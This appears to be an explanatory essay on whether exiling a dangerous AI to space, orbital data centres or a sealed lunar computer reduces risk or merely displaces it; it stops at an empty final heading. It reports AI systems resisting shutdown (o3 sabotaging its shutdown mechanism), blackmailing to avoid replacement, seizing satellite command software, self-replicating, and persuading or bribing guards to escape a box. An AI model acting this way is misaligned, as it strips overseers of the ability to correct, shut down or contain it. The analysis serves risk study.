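# Whether Moving a Dangerous AI Beyond Reach Removes the Risk or Only Displaces It

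## What it means to put an AI out of reach

Putting an AI out of reach means moving it where the people responsible for it can no longer observe, correct, switch off or retrieve it. A few writers on AI risk have proposed this for systems too dangerous to keep. Some have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Others mean a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, which might not let anyone correct or delete it. Most of the proposals involve space, and they range from orbital data centres to giving a superintelligence the means to leave Earth for good.

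Suppose a company trains an AI and finds in testing that it lies to its testers and copies files it has no permission to touch. Retraining fails. The company installs the system on a spacecraft with its own power supply, launches it on a path out of the solar system and wipes the machines at home. People on Earth now have one fewer dangerous computer near them. Has the company reduced the total danger or passed it to someone else?

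### Reach, and the ways of giving it up

Reach is the ability to observe, correct, switch off or retrieve a system after someone has moved it. Some of these abilities can be lost while others remain, as with the space probe Voyager 1. On 14 November 2026, just before the probe reached one light-day from Earth (about 25.9 billion kilometres), the mission team learned that it had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). It was still broadcasting a carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries the data. A command takes 24 hours to reach the probe, and the reply takes another 24 (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). The data had not returned by 27 November, but engineers fixed a similar fault from November 2023 by the following June (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right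 as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). So NASA can observe Voyager 1 a little, correct it slowly and never retrieve it. A diaphragm in one of its fuel tanks is also breaking up, and if that disables the thrusters, the antenna will drift away from Earth and NASA will lose its remaining reach.

Unlike Voyager 1, an AI might make use of the communication delay. At a distance of one light-day, at least two days pass between the first sign of trouble aboard and the arrival of any command to stop it, and software can do a lot of work in that time. Light reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, so the same exchange there takes under three seconds.

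An AI is within reach if its makers can read its logs, change it and cut its power. Containment means holding it behind barriers but within reach. Exile means sending it, or letting it go, to a place where it is out of reach. Destruction means leaving no working copy. Offloading means moving an AI or its hardware to a place where its hazards fall on others or oversight is weaker, whether or not its makers lose reach. A firm that houses a risky system in a country with lax rules and runs it remotely from home has offloaded it without exiling it, while launching it towards an inhabited world would both exile and offload it.

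A model that has been switched off can be started again by anyone who holds its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledges to keep the weights of every publicly released Claude model for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired Claude model is contained rather than destroyed.

An AI can also be beyond its makers' reach without leaving Earth, if it has spread across computers they do not control. Much of the later discussion of copies comes from this case.

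### Why an AI differs from a barrel of waste

*Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2011), a safety standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, distinguishes storage, where the operator intends to retrieve the waste, from disposal, where the operator does not, though retrieval may still be possible. Containing an AI resembles storage and exiling it resembles disposal, up to a point. The agency does not expect a disposal site to contain all the waste forever, and accepts this because the waste becomes less hazardous over time. That reasoning suits a passive substance but applies poorly to an AI, first of all because an AI can be copied.

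Unlike a barrel of waste, an AI can be copied, so moving a computer that holds one may leave other copies behind. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers run instances of the weights on separate chips and save checkpoints. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem and concludes that even a developer who has erased every copy may be unable to prove it to anyone else. Tamper-proof logs would not prove it either, because an attacker might extract weights through the physical signals that hardware gives off, and this would be easier for the developer than for any outsider.

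Exile does not solve that problem. If the company in the example could show that the copy on the spacecraft was the only one, it could erase that copy and cancel the launch. Exile therefore makes people on Earth no safer than successful deletion would, and it adds the dangers of the journey. There is reason to choose it only where deletion is unavailable or unacceptable, for instance because the AI would resist deletion but not departure, or because people think destroying it is wrong. Both reasons are plausible, as Anthropic's grounds for preserving its models include shutdown-avoidant behaviour and, more speculatively, the models' welfare.

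Once a developer has published a model's weights, the model can no longer be put out of reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall the weights, since anyone can download, modify and run the model on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards on such models fairly easily, and it calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation. Removing a model also leaves behind the knowledge of how to build one. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. Even at the lower rate, another developer could before long train a system as capable as the one removed.

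A bargain in which one copy of an AI leaves and the others accept deletion gives the others something only if they care what happens to the copy that leaves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that copies of the same weights may be separate agents, so that what happens to one would not matter to another. The evidence on how models behave is mixed. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told they were the only copy, and the paper takes this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But o3 also resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", so the results may reflect the wording as much as any settled concern.

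An AI might also resist being moved out of reach. Barnett describes systems that could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts at shutdown, abilities that researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation. Not every system with these abilities would be dangerous, but a dangerous one would be very hard to stop. He cites a study by the research organisation RAND of countermeasures as drastic as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and disabling the global internet, and doubts that even these would suffice, partly because some data centres have shielding. A system might act even before departure, so loading a capable AI onto a rocket against its goals could be the most dangerous part of the plan. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue against its own replacement by ethical means, but turned to misaligned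 behaviour when the scenario left it no ethical options.

An AI that is physically out of reach may still be able to communicate. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an unaligned superintelligence would spread fastest by radio rather than by ship, transmitting a signal that leads the receiving civilisation to download and run a copy of the AI. This is speculation, and it requires a receiver able to decode the signal and careless enough to execute it. Still, it shows that the region at risk extends beyond the spacecraft's path to anyone within range of its transmitter, including people on Earth.

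The AI may also come back if it has engines or the materials to build them, whereas a barrel on an escape path follows a course set by its launch speed and gravity. The AI may not become safer with time either, since it may gain hardware and skill. This depends on the craft. A lone computer powered by decaying plutonium will lose power, as Voyager 1 is doing, but a system that can mine and manufacture will not.

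### Counting the harm

The people who moved a hazard will naturally look at how much safer they have become. A fuller account has to include everyone. Call anyone who bears the risk after the move, whether known or merely possible, a receiving party, and call risk that falls on one group because another group or an earlier time has passed it on displaced risk. Then:

*total expected harm after the move = harm on Earth + harm from the move itself + harm to receiving parties*

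Expected harm is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose, using invented numbers, the AI in the example has a 10% chance of causing a 100-unit loss on Earth if it stays, an expected harm of 10. After the launch, a 1% chance of that loss remains because the AI might return. Transit adds a 2% chance of a 100-unit loss, also on Earth, through an accident or an escape during loading. Whoever is at the destination faces a 10% chance of losing 80 units.

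| Expected harm | AI stays | AI leaves, someone at the destination | AI leaves, nobody there | AI leaves, someone there, equally dangerous copy on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| From the move | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| To receiving parties | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 3 | 20 |

If someone lives at the destination, Earth's share drops from 10 to 3 but the total rises to 11, so the launch looks like a success from Earth even though it makes things slightly worse overall. If nobody lives there, the total falls to 3. The last column shows the copying problem. A forgotten backup restores the original danger on Earth, and the launch only adds to it.

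In practice, nobody would know whether the destination was empty. If the chance that someone is there is *r*, the total becomes 3 + 8*r*, so the launch lowers the total from 10 as long as *r* is under 87.5%. If the possible loss at the destination were 800 units instead of 80, the total would be 3 + 80*r*, and the launch would lower the total from 10 only if *r* were below 8.75%. The result therefore depends on how likely it is that someone is there and how much they could lose, and an AI that keeps expanding increases both.

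Losing the ability to reach an AI raises the probabilities in the sum of expected harms, because a fault that someone could have corrected in a contained system goes uncorrected in an exiled one. The sum also weights harm equally regardless of who suffers it, and does not account for consent.

This accounting draws on an old idea in the study of regulation. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, observed that a safety rule can reduce a risk or simply transfer it from one bearer to another, though he allowed that many rules, if not most, work without any conspicuous shift. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, calls the danger a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the dangers it creates "countervailing risks." As one example, he cites official American figures showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Total deaths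 fell, but some of the remaining harm had moved to people other than those the airbags were saving. Wiener accepts that measures can have side effects. He wants regulators to seek the largest gap between the harm removed and the harm added, and where possible a "risk-superior" option that lowers both, such as an airbag that adjusts to the size of the passenger. Correcting a dangerous AI, or deleting it in a way others could verify, would be such an option.

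Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, says one reason regulators often neglect side effects is that the people affected are not heard, though children in cars at least had parents who could complain for them. He also notes that we can't rely on learning from experience to manage the most extreme catastrophes, because they are too rare and too destructive to wait for one before adjusting policy. These catastrophes make the strongest case for precautions, but the precautions can carry catastrophic risks of their own, which also have to be weighed.

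### Comparisons, and what repetition does

There is no record of exiling an AI to study, so the main comparisons have to come from two activities that already send things beyond recall. METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) means deliberately sending signals to possible civilisations elsewhere. One sender with a strong enough transmitter can act for the whole planet, and nobody can call the signal back. Planetary protection is a set of rules that limit carrying living things between Earth and other worlds. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a scientific body, writes the international policy.

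In both, people act more than once, and a small risk per attempt adds up. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With the 2% transit risk from the example, a company that exiles a single AI faces a 2% chance of failure. An industry that does so routinely faces a chance of at least one failure of about 18% after ten launches and about 64% after fifty.

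The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Fifty copies of one AI on identical rockets don't provide independent attempts, because they share goals and design faults. In the extreme case, the chance of any failure stays at 2%, but if one attempt fails, all fifty do.

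## Running AI in orbit

Companies are already planning to move AI off Earth, but for electricity and quicker permits, not safety. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite communications, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. This was the first such authorisation in US history, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. SpaceX calls the constellation Starmind. Its computers would orbit a few hundred kilometres up, close enough for radio signals to reach them in milliseconds, but technicians could not visit them.

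### What SpaceX plans to build

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The company wanted to meet the "explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (filing quoted in Fortune, 2026). In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) again stressed abundant solar energy and the possibility of shedding heat into space. Ex Terra's *SpaceX Files Application for Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center System* noted that SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at roughly the time of the application. As a result, the firm that builds the rockets and flies the satellites now also trains AI models that could run on them.

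*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the approved version would orbit lower, at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, with satellites 70 to 75 metres in size. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half the constellation by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). Newsweek adds that the order does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch the full million, so the number is best read as a ceiling. The FCC usually requires operators to launch half their satellites within six years and the rest within nine, and to post a bond of up to five million dollars. SpaceX had asked the agency to waive both the deadlines and the bond.

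SpaceX's competitors include Google and Blue Origin, which have their own plans, and a Chinese project called the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which has already run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 on satellites in orbit.

### Whether it would work

A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets almost constant sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, but launching it is expensive. In May 2026, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, which focuses on how far launch prices would have to fall. It puts the current price at about $1,500 per kilogram. At $250, solar power in orbit would cost the same as round-the-clock solar power from an off-grid plant on Earth, and at $50 it would be cheaper than any power source now available on the ground.

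Power is only part of the bill. Forethought also estimated the full cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, with $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case:

| Where the computers run | Cost over five years, per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
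| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Orbital data centres start to compete with those on the ground when launch prices fall to around $100 per kilogram. To reach that price, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship, its largest rocket, about ten times. By early 2026 it had reflown one booster but had never reused the upper stage, and it was still making test flights in November. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment than data centres use now.

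The best-known technical doubt is about heat. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, points out that a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. Tokos cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators.

That figure doesn't necessarily rule out a data centre in orbit, because warmer radiators can be much smaller. The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature (*P* = *εσT*⁴ per square metre, where *ε* measures how well the surface emits heat and *σ* is a physical constant). After subtracting the heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth, Forethought calculates that a two-sided panel sheds 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. At those rates, 200,000 square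 metres would cool a data centre of roughly 125 to 175 megawatts. With the heavier of Forethought's two panel designs, the radiators would weigh about 720 tonnes, or five Starship loads.

But nobody has flown radiators that light at this scale. If engineers could not improve on the 1990s design used on the International Space Station, Forethought estimates that costs would rise by $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. That would bring the orbital total to $38.5 billion and eliminate the advantage over a grid connection. Tokos is right that the technology is unproven, but the uncertainty is more about cost than physics.

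Both sources regard maintenance as a serious problem. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, as in a large cluster run by Meta. Technicians replace failed chips on Earth, but in orbit the chips would stay broken, so after five years the satellites would have lost about 38% of their computing power (1 − 0.91⁵).

Forethought concludes that orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 but could take much of the new capacity in the decade after. In its slow scenario, companies launch about 4 gigawatts of computing during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for perhaps half a gigawatt. Forethought assumes that no transformative AI arrives first, so its forecast leaves out the systems that people have proposed exiling.

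### Three kinds of reach

Physical reach is the ability to get to the hardware to repair, retrieve or destroy it. Operational reach is the ability to see what a system is doing and send it commands that work. Legal reach is an authority's power to order the people in charge to do these things and to punish them if they refuse. A data centre in orbit, unlike one on the ground, is not normally within all three.

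People lose most physical access to an AI's hardware once it is launched into orbit. Forethought expects operators to treat the satellites as "fire-and-forget", launching replacements when they fail. Nobody can cut off the power either, because it comes from sunlight. The remaining option is to destroy the satellites. The operator can steer a working satellite into the atmosphere to burn up, which is simpler than demolishing a building. If the satellite no longer follows commands, someone would have to shoot it down. Forethought estimates that each anti-satellite shot would cost tens of millions of dollars, while replacing the satellite would cost a few million. Even at $10 million each, shooting down a million satellites would cost $10 trillion, and the debris would endanger everyone else's spacecraft.

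Operators would keep almost all of their remote access to an AI in orbit. The satellites would pass data by laser to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, which would relay it to the ground. SpaceX's technical filing also describes a backup radio channel for tracking and commanding the satellites, including while they climb to their orbits and descend. The delay is so short that, for dealing with an ordinary fault, this is about as good as having the machine in another city.

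A misaligned AI is a harder case, because a command to switch off works only if something aboard carries it out. If the AI gained control of the software that handles commands, it could ignore the operator's instructions. A backup radio would help if it were wired to a separate computer that could cut power to the AI's chips and was protected from changes by the AI. The ground stations need protecting too. In 2022 attackers disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe through a single weakness in the ground systems of the operator Viasat. An intruder, whether a person or an AI, who took over the control centre of a large constellation might command every satellite in it.

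### Whose law applies overhead

Satellites are subject to law under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both the United States and China. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which the "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. A Starmind satellite on the American register would therefore remain under American jurisdiction, and the United States would answer to other countries for SpaceX's conduct. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek that the US must also act with "due regard" for other states' interests, a duty set out in Article IX.

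Forethought nevertheless warns that AI developers could exploit jurisdictional ambiguities in space. The treaty settles which state controls a registered satellite, but it does not define the "appropriate" state, and an orbital data centre could involve several. A firm in one country might own the satellite, a second country might register it, and a developer in a third might transmit the model to it by radio. Companies could choose to register satellites in countries with light rules, as shipowners do with ships. Domestic laws on data centres may also not apply in orbit unless legislators extend them. Article VIII was written for objects and crews, and it is unclear how far control of a satellite extends to a foreign company's software running on it.

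Even where jurisdiction is clear, a government has to enforce it from the ground. It could inspect the company's records but could not send anyone to check them against the hardware. The Outer Space Treaty gives states a reciprocal right to visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not their satellites in orbit. Telescopes can show where a satellite is but not what it is computing. A court could seize the ground stations and the codes that control the satellites, but not the satellites. To shut a satellite down, the government would order the company to send the command, which would work only if the company complied and the satellite responded.

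Still, the people who run the system live and work on Earth. A court can fine SpaceX or jail its executives as easily as if the computers were in Texas, and a law that binds AI developers also applies when they rent computers in orbit. Moving the computers to orbit mainly disadvantages authorities that do not want to rely on the company's word.

Other governments have fewer options because they have no jurisdiction over an American satellite. In practice, they can refuse it radio spectrum and ground stations in their own territory, or jam it. According to Forethought, Iran's jamming of Starlink in 2026 disrupted more than 80% of the data sent before SpaceX adapted and cut the loss to around 10% in some areas. Radisic argues that domestic licensing alone should not settle decisions with global consequences, and wants them to go through the UN's space committee and the International Telecommunication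 Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies.

The supervision that Article VI requires is also thin for AI. SpaceX must report to the FCC twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed, how many have communicated with Earth and how many it has taken out of service. The FCC's questions about orbital debris cover tethers, fuel tanks and droplets of leaked liquid, which made sense for satellites that relay signals. Tokos says that the FCC oversees spectrum, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees launches and a third agency protects federal satellite systems, and that the three coordinate too little. None of those jobs includes checking how an AI behaves.

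### Whether orbit makes an AI safer

Running AI in orbit has one clear security benefit, because spies who want to steal a model's weights often need an insider or access to the machines, and in orbit they would have neither. Forethought suggests launching the satellites empty, sending up the weights over an encrypted link and never sending them back down. It judges that this would make theft substantially harder but leave the ground stations and the pre-launch supply chain exposed. The same measures would also keep out inspectors. The developer will almost certainly keep another copy of the weights on the ground, where it could still be stolen. Links between satellites now carry about 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far too little for training the largest models, so Forethought expects orbital computers mostly to run models trained on the ground.

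The data link also does little to stop an AI from copying itself out. Barnett estimated that the top open models take up around a terabyte, which takes 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second and a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. An operator might notice a transfer of that size, but a busy data centre sends out a lot of data anyway.

Dependence on Earth looks more promising as a safeguard. Nobody makes chips in orbit, so an AI cut off from launches could not replace its hardware. By Forethought's estimates, the solar panels would lose 8% of their output each year, and the thrusters would last about five years. At higher altitudes, radiation would wear out the memory sooner. But an abandoned constellation would still have 91% of its chips after one year and 62% after five, which would give a capable AI plenty of time to do harm. A data centre on the ground also needs spare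 parts, and someone can cut off its electricity immediately.

Above all, an orbital data centre exists to serve people on Earth. The connection it uses to answer customers' questions would also let a misaligned model break into a bank or manipulate a user, whatever its altitude. In the invented example with an expected harm of 10 on Earth, moving the AI to orbit leaves the 10 in place and adds the hazards of launch and debris. An operator could reduce the expected harm by cutting the link, but the data centre would then earn nothing. Running an AI without a link is a separate proposal, which involves a sealed computer on the Moon.

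It also matters who can shut the system down. Forethought considers Starship the only near-term route to large-scale computing in orbit, and worries about how much power that gives SpaceX. Tokos notes that Anthropic has shown interest in orbital data centres through a partnership with SpaceX, and that Google is in talks with the company. A developer that rented space on Starmind could shut down its own model only through a network that a competitor controls. This might add a second check on a dangerous system, but it might also delay a shutdown while the two companies argue over whether to go ahead.

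The operator of an orbital data centre can still control it, so the data centre is not in exile. It would be close to exile if an AI took over the command system but kept its connection to the ground. People could then no longer operate the data centre, but the AI would still be a danger to them.

Running AI in orbit offloads the hazards of the hardware, and those of the AI to the extent that inspection gets harder. The AI's hazards stay with the people who already faced them, but oversight becomes weaker. Residents who object to a data centre on the ground can often delay it, and one industry tracker estimated that local opposition had blocked or held up $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025, but residents have no comparable say over a satellite. The hazards of the hardware move to others. SpaceX promises in its filing that each satellite will have less than a 1% chance of losing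 control after a strike by small debris. Across a million satellites, a rate just under that limit would leave almost 10,000 drifting through orbits that every country uses. Starlink's record is far better, with no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, though nobody has run a constellation of a million satellites. Burning up old satellites would also put metal into the upper atmosphere. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would deposit 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the large constellations companies now plan, with uncertain effects on the ozone layer.

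In the January filing, SpaceX did propose something like exile for some satellites, which it would retire into orbits around the Sun, where nobody is likely to fetch them. It would first remove their stored energy to prevent explosions, in line with FCC debris rules. Those rules do not require the operator to erase the computers' memory.

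## A sealed computer on the Moon

A computer with no customers could be placed further away than an orbital data centre and connected by a much narrower link. The best-known version comes from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, asked whether people could safely examine a message from space that contained an AI. They imagined running the AI on a sealed computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs in place to destroy it if necessary.

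### The message and the box

Most messages would not need a sealed computer. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, and any harm would come from what it meant. But the sender of a long message would probably compress it, and nobody can work through billions of decompression steps by hand, so a computer would have to run code that the sender wrote.

An alien virus would probably not infect that computer by accident, because senders hundreds of light years away could not know how human machines work, as Cooper and Ejaz (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, point out. An AI could get around this if people chose to build the machine it needed. In Hippke and Learned's story, the message opens with a friendly greeting and offers a galactic library in the form of an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions. A small group inside a government keeps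 the message secret and builds a computer on the Moon to run it. The group can watch the AI and blow it up at any time, so this is containment. (Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids installing nuclear weapons on the Moon, but Hippke and Learned leave the choice of safety device to the reader.)

They think the plan fails because the AI is useless unless people talk to it, and a clever enough AI could persuade them. Its first request might be modest, such as 10% more computing power in exchange for a cure for cancer. Accepting looks reasonable but starts a trade with no obvious place to stop. The cure might turn out to be blueprints for tiny robots that nobody understands, and someone would have to decide whether to release the robots. The AI might also make a private offer at night to a guard whose daughter is dying.

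Even if every guard refused to release the AI, one of them might talk about it after work. Some of the public might then want it released for religious reasons, or because it said it was in pain. Hippke and Learned doubt that a democracy could keep it confined if a majority wanted it released, and they expect that any dictatorship that tried would eventually fall. The bombs don't solve this problem, since they work only if someone is still willing to set them off.

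On whether an AI could talk its way out, Hippke and Learned say current research shows that even well-designed boxes are useless, but one of the two works they cite is milder. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an AI that can only answer questions "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but remains potentially dangerous. Cooper and Ejaz add a more recent hint. When Claude Opus 4 turned to misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's replacement tests, it tried to blackmail a fictional engineer over a supposed affair, which makes it easier to imagine an AI putting pressure on a guard.

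The bombs can stop the program on the Moon, but the recording of the message that contains it is still on Earth, where a telescope picked it up. If the sender is still transmitting, other people can record the message too, and Hippke and Learned accept that containment is impossible once amateurs can receive it. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, expects that if tens of thousands of people had the program, someone would run it out of curiosity. Governments might also race to run it for fear that a rival would do so first.

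### Why they would read it anyway

Hippke and Learned conclude that people who receive a complex message must either destroy it or accept some risk. They still "strongly encourage" reading it, because they think the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large.

Turchin gives a reason to doubt that the risk is so small. A civilisation taken over by a self-copying message might spend most of its resources sending the message on, whereas Earth spends about a hundred-millionth of its own on sending messages. By Turchin's rough estimate, one infected civilisation would send as many signals as ten million healthy ones. Hostile senders could therefore be extremely rare and still account for half the messages anyone receives. This assumes that such messages exist, and Turchin thinks the conditions they require are not very likely to occur together.

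Turchin also describes a case in which running the program would make sense. If humanity had only a 1% chance of surviving on its own, an alien AI with a 50% chance of saving it and a 50% chance of killing it would raise its chance of survival fiftyfold. But if a civilisation had a 90% chance of surviving unaided, the same gamble would cut that chance to 50%.

### Whether escape is certain

Hippke and Learned argue that if there is a "non-zero prison escape probability in any single time period", the AI will eventually escape. They are right if the probability stays the same. At 0.1% a year, the chance of escape within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods.

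But if the yearly chance of escape starts at 0.1% and shrinks steadily, halving every ten years, the total chance never exceeds about 1.5%, however long the box stands, even though the yearly chance never reaches zero.

To see why, suppose the chance of escape is *p*₁ in the first year, *p*₂ in the second if the AI is still inside, and so on. The chance that it never escapes is then (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…. When the yearly chances are small, this is close to *e* raised to the power −(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …). As long as escape is not certain in any single year, the AI has some chance of staying inside forever exactly when the sum of the yearly chances is finite. The sum is about 0.015 in the halving case, but it grows without limit if the yearly chance is constant.

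The cryptographer Martin Hellman made the same argument about nuclear war in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), comparing deterrence to repeated Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has a 66.5% chance of being shot within six pulls and a 97.4% chance within twenty. Hellman added that the result is the same even if the probability varies with time, but the halving case shows that this is wrong in general.

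A falling chance is not always enough, though. The table compares four patterns, each starting at 0.1% a year:

| Yearly chance of escape | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 1 million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Halves every ten years | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Halves every ten years until it reaches 0.01%, then stays there | 2.0% | 10% | over 99.99% | 100% |
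| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 100% |

In the last row, the chance of escape is 0.1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. These chances add up to infinity, so escape is eventually certain, but after a million years the total chance is still slightly lower than in the halving case. A box can therefore be fairly safe even if escape is eventually certain. For anyone deciding whether to build one, the total chance over the next few centuries matters more than the total over infinite time.

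### What could make the chance fall

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes two ways technological development can reduce existential risk once a risky technology exists. It can bring solutions sooner, and it can make a society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Both could apply to the sealed computer. Its keepers could improve their monitoring while the AI stayed on its original hardware, and a richer world could afford more and better guards. The AI's bribes might also lose value, since an offer to cure cancer would not tempt a guard if hospitals already had a cure.

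Other changes would raise the chance. The AI would learn more about people from every conversation and might find an unforeseen weakness. Guards who had seen nothing go wrong for fifty years might stop checking. Even if the safeguards kept improving, ordinary human error could keep the yearly chance from falling below some minimum. In the third row of the table, a minimum of only 0.01% raises the total over 1,000 years from 1.5% to 10%. Halving the chance every ten years for centuries would take an unusually disciplined institution, and most of its staff would have had no part in the decision to build the box.

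Ending the experiment is a more reliable way to keep the sum finite. If the AI has a 0.1% chance of escaping each year and its keepers destroy the box after ten years, the total chance of escape is about 1%. If they set no date but each year had a 1% chance of deciding to destroy it, the chance that the AI ever escaped would be about 9% (0.1 divided by 1.1). Hellman's model similarly includes a "world beyond war" that people could enter and never leave, which would end the game of roulette. Destroying the box works only if the keepers also destroy every other copy of the AI and the AI has not talked them out of it.

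### A superintelligence on the Moon

In January 2025, the blogger alby13 proposed the same design for AI made on Earth. *Preventing Existential Threat from Artificial Superintelligence* (alby13, 2025) suggests housing a superintelligence on the Moon, where a small nuclear reactor would power it and satellites, rovers and drones would watch it. People on Earth would monitor everything it sent and received, and would keep it away from lunar soil and ice, which it might use to build tools, engines or transmitters.

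The blog says the cold lunar night, at about −173°C, would help cool the computers. But the lunar day lasts two weeks and reaches 127°C, so they would need large radiators, an underground site or a crater near a pole that never gets sunlight. The blog also concedes that the project would be very expensive, and suggests trying it first with less advanced systems.

Distance provides some safety. An AI on the Moon has no factories, laboratories or power stations nearby to take over. To reach Earth physically, it would have to build a rocket, which its keepers would have a good chance of seeing, and the trip took the Apollo astronauts about three days. The keepers could also destroy the site without hurting anyone nearby. These advantages assume that the AI has no machines it could use for mining or building, which is why the rule about soil and ice matters so much.

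A message, by contrast, takes little more than a second to travel between the Moon and Earth, though the keepers could severely limit the link's data rate. If it carried only text, at 1,000 characters a second, a one-terabyte model would need almost 32 years to copy itself to Earth. A one-gigabyte program, closer to the size Turchin has in mind for an alien AI, would need less than 12 days. Even 1,000 characters a second is faster than anyone can read, so the AI could still make an offer to a guard.

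The proposal admits that the AI might manipulate its handlers or hide harmful information in its messages. In one place it calls for one-way communication, but that does not solve the problem. A link that only carries messages from Earth would keep the AI from answering questions, while one that only carries messages from the Moon would keep people from asking them and still let them read whatever the AI decides to tell them. A vault under a mountain with the same text link would expose its guards to the same persuasion and be easier for technicians to reach.

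One proposed safeguard is a dead man's switch, which would shut the AI down unless someone regularly entered a password. If the keepers lost interest or a war cut the link, the AI would shut down instead of running unwatched. But a keeper whom the AI had won over would go on entering the password.

Boundaries can also fail without anyone being persuaded. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic faulted the models' behaviour, but people had also misconfigured the tests and left an internet connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error in the first three cases to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the tests.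 A computer on the Moon would have fewer connections to check, but its messages would still arrive at a ground station full of ordinary computers, where someone could make the same kind of mistake.

If the keepers removed the link altogether, they would get no answers from the AI and could not read its logs, so they would lose much of their reach. A computer with no link but a working bomb would still be safer than an AI leaving the solar system, but the AI inside would be no more useful than a deleted one. The main reason left to build such a computer would be that the keepers thought deleting the AI was wrong, and they would then have to decide whether leaving it shut inside was any better.

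## Letting a superintelligence leave Earth

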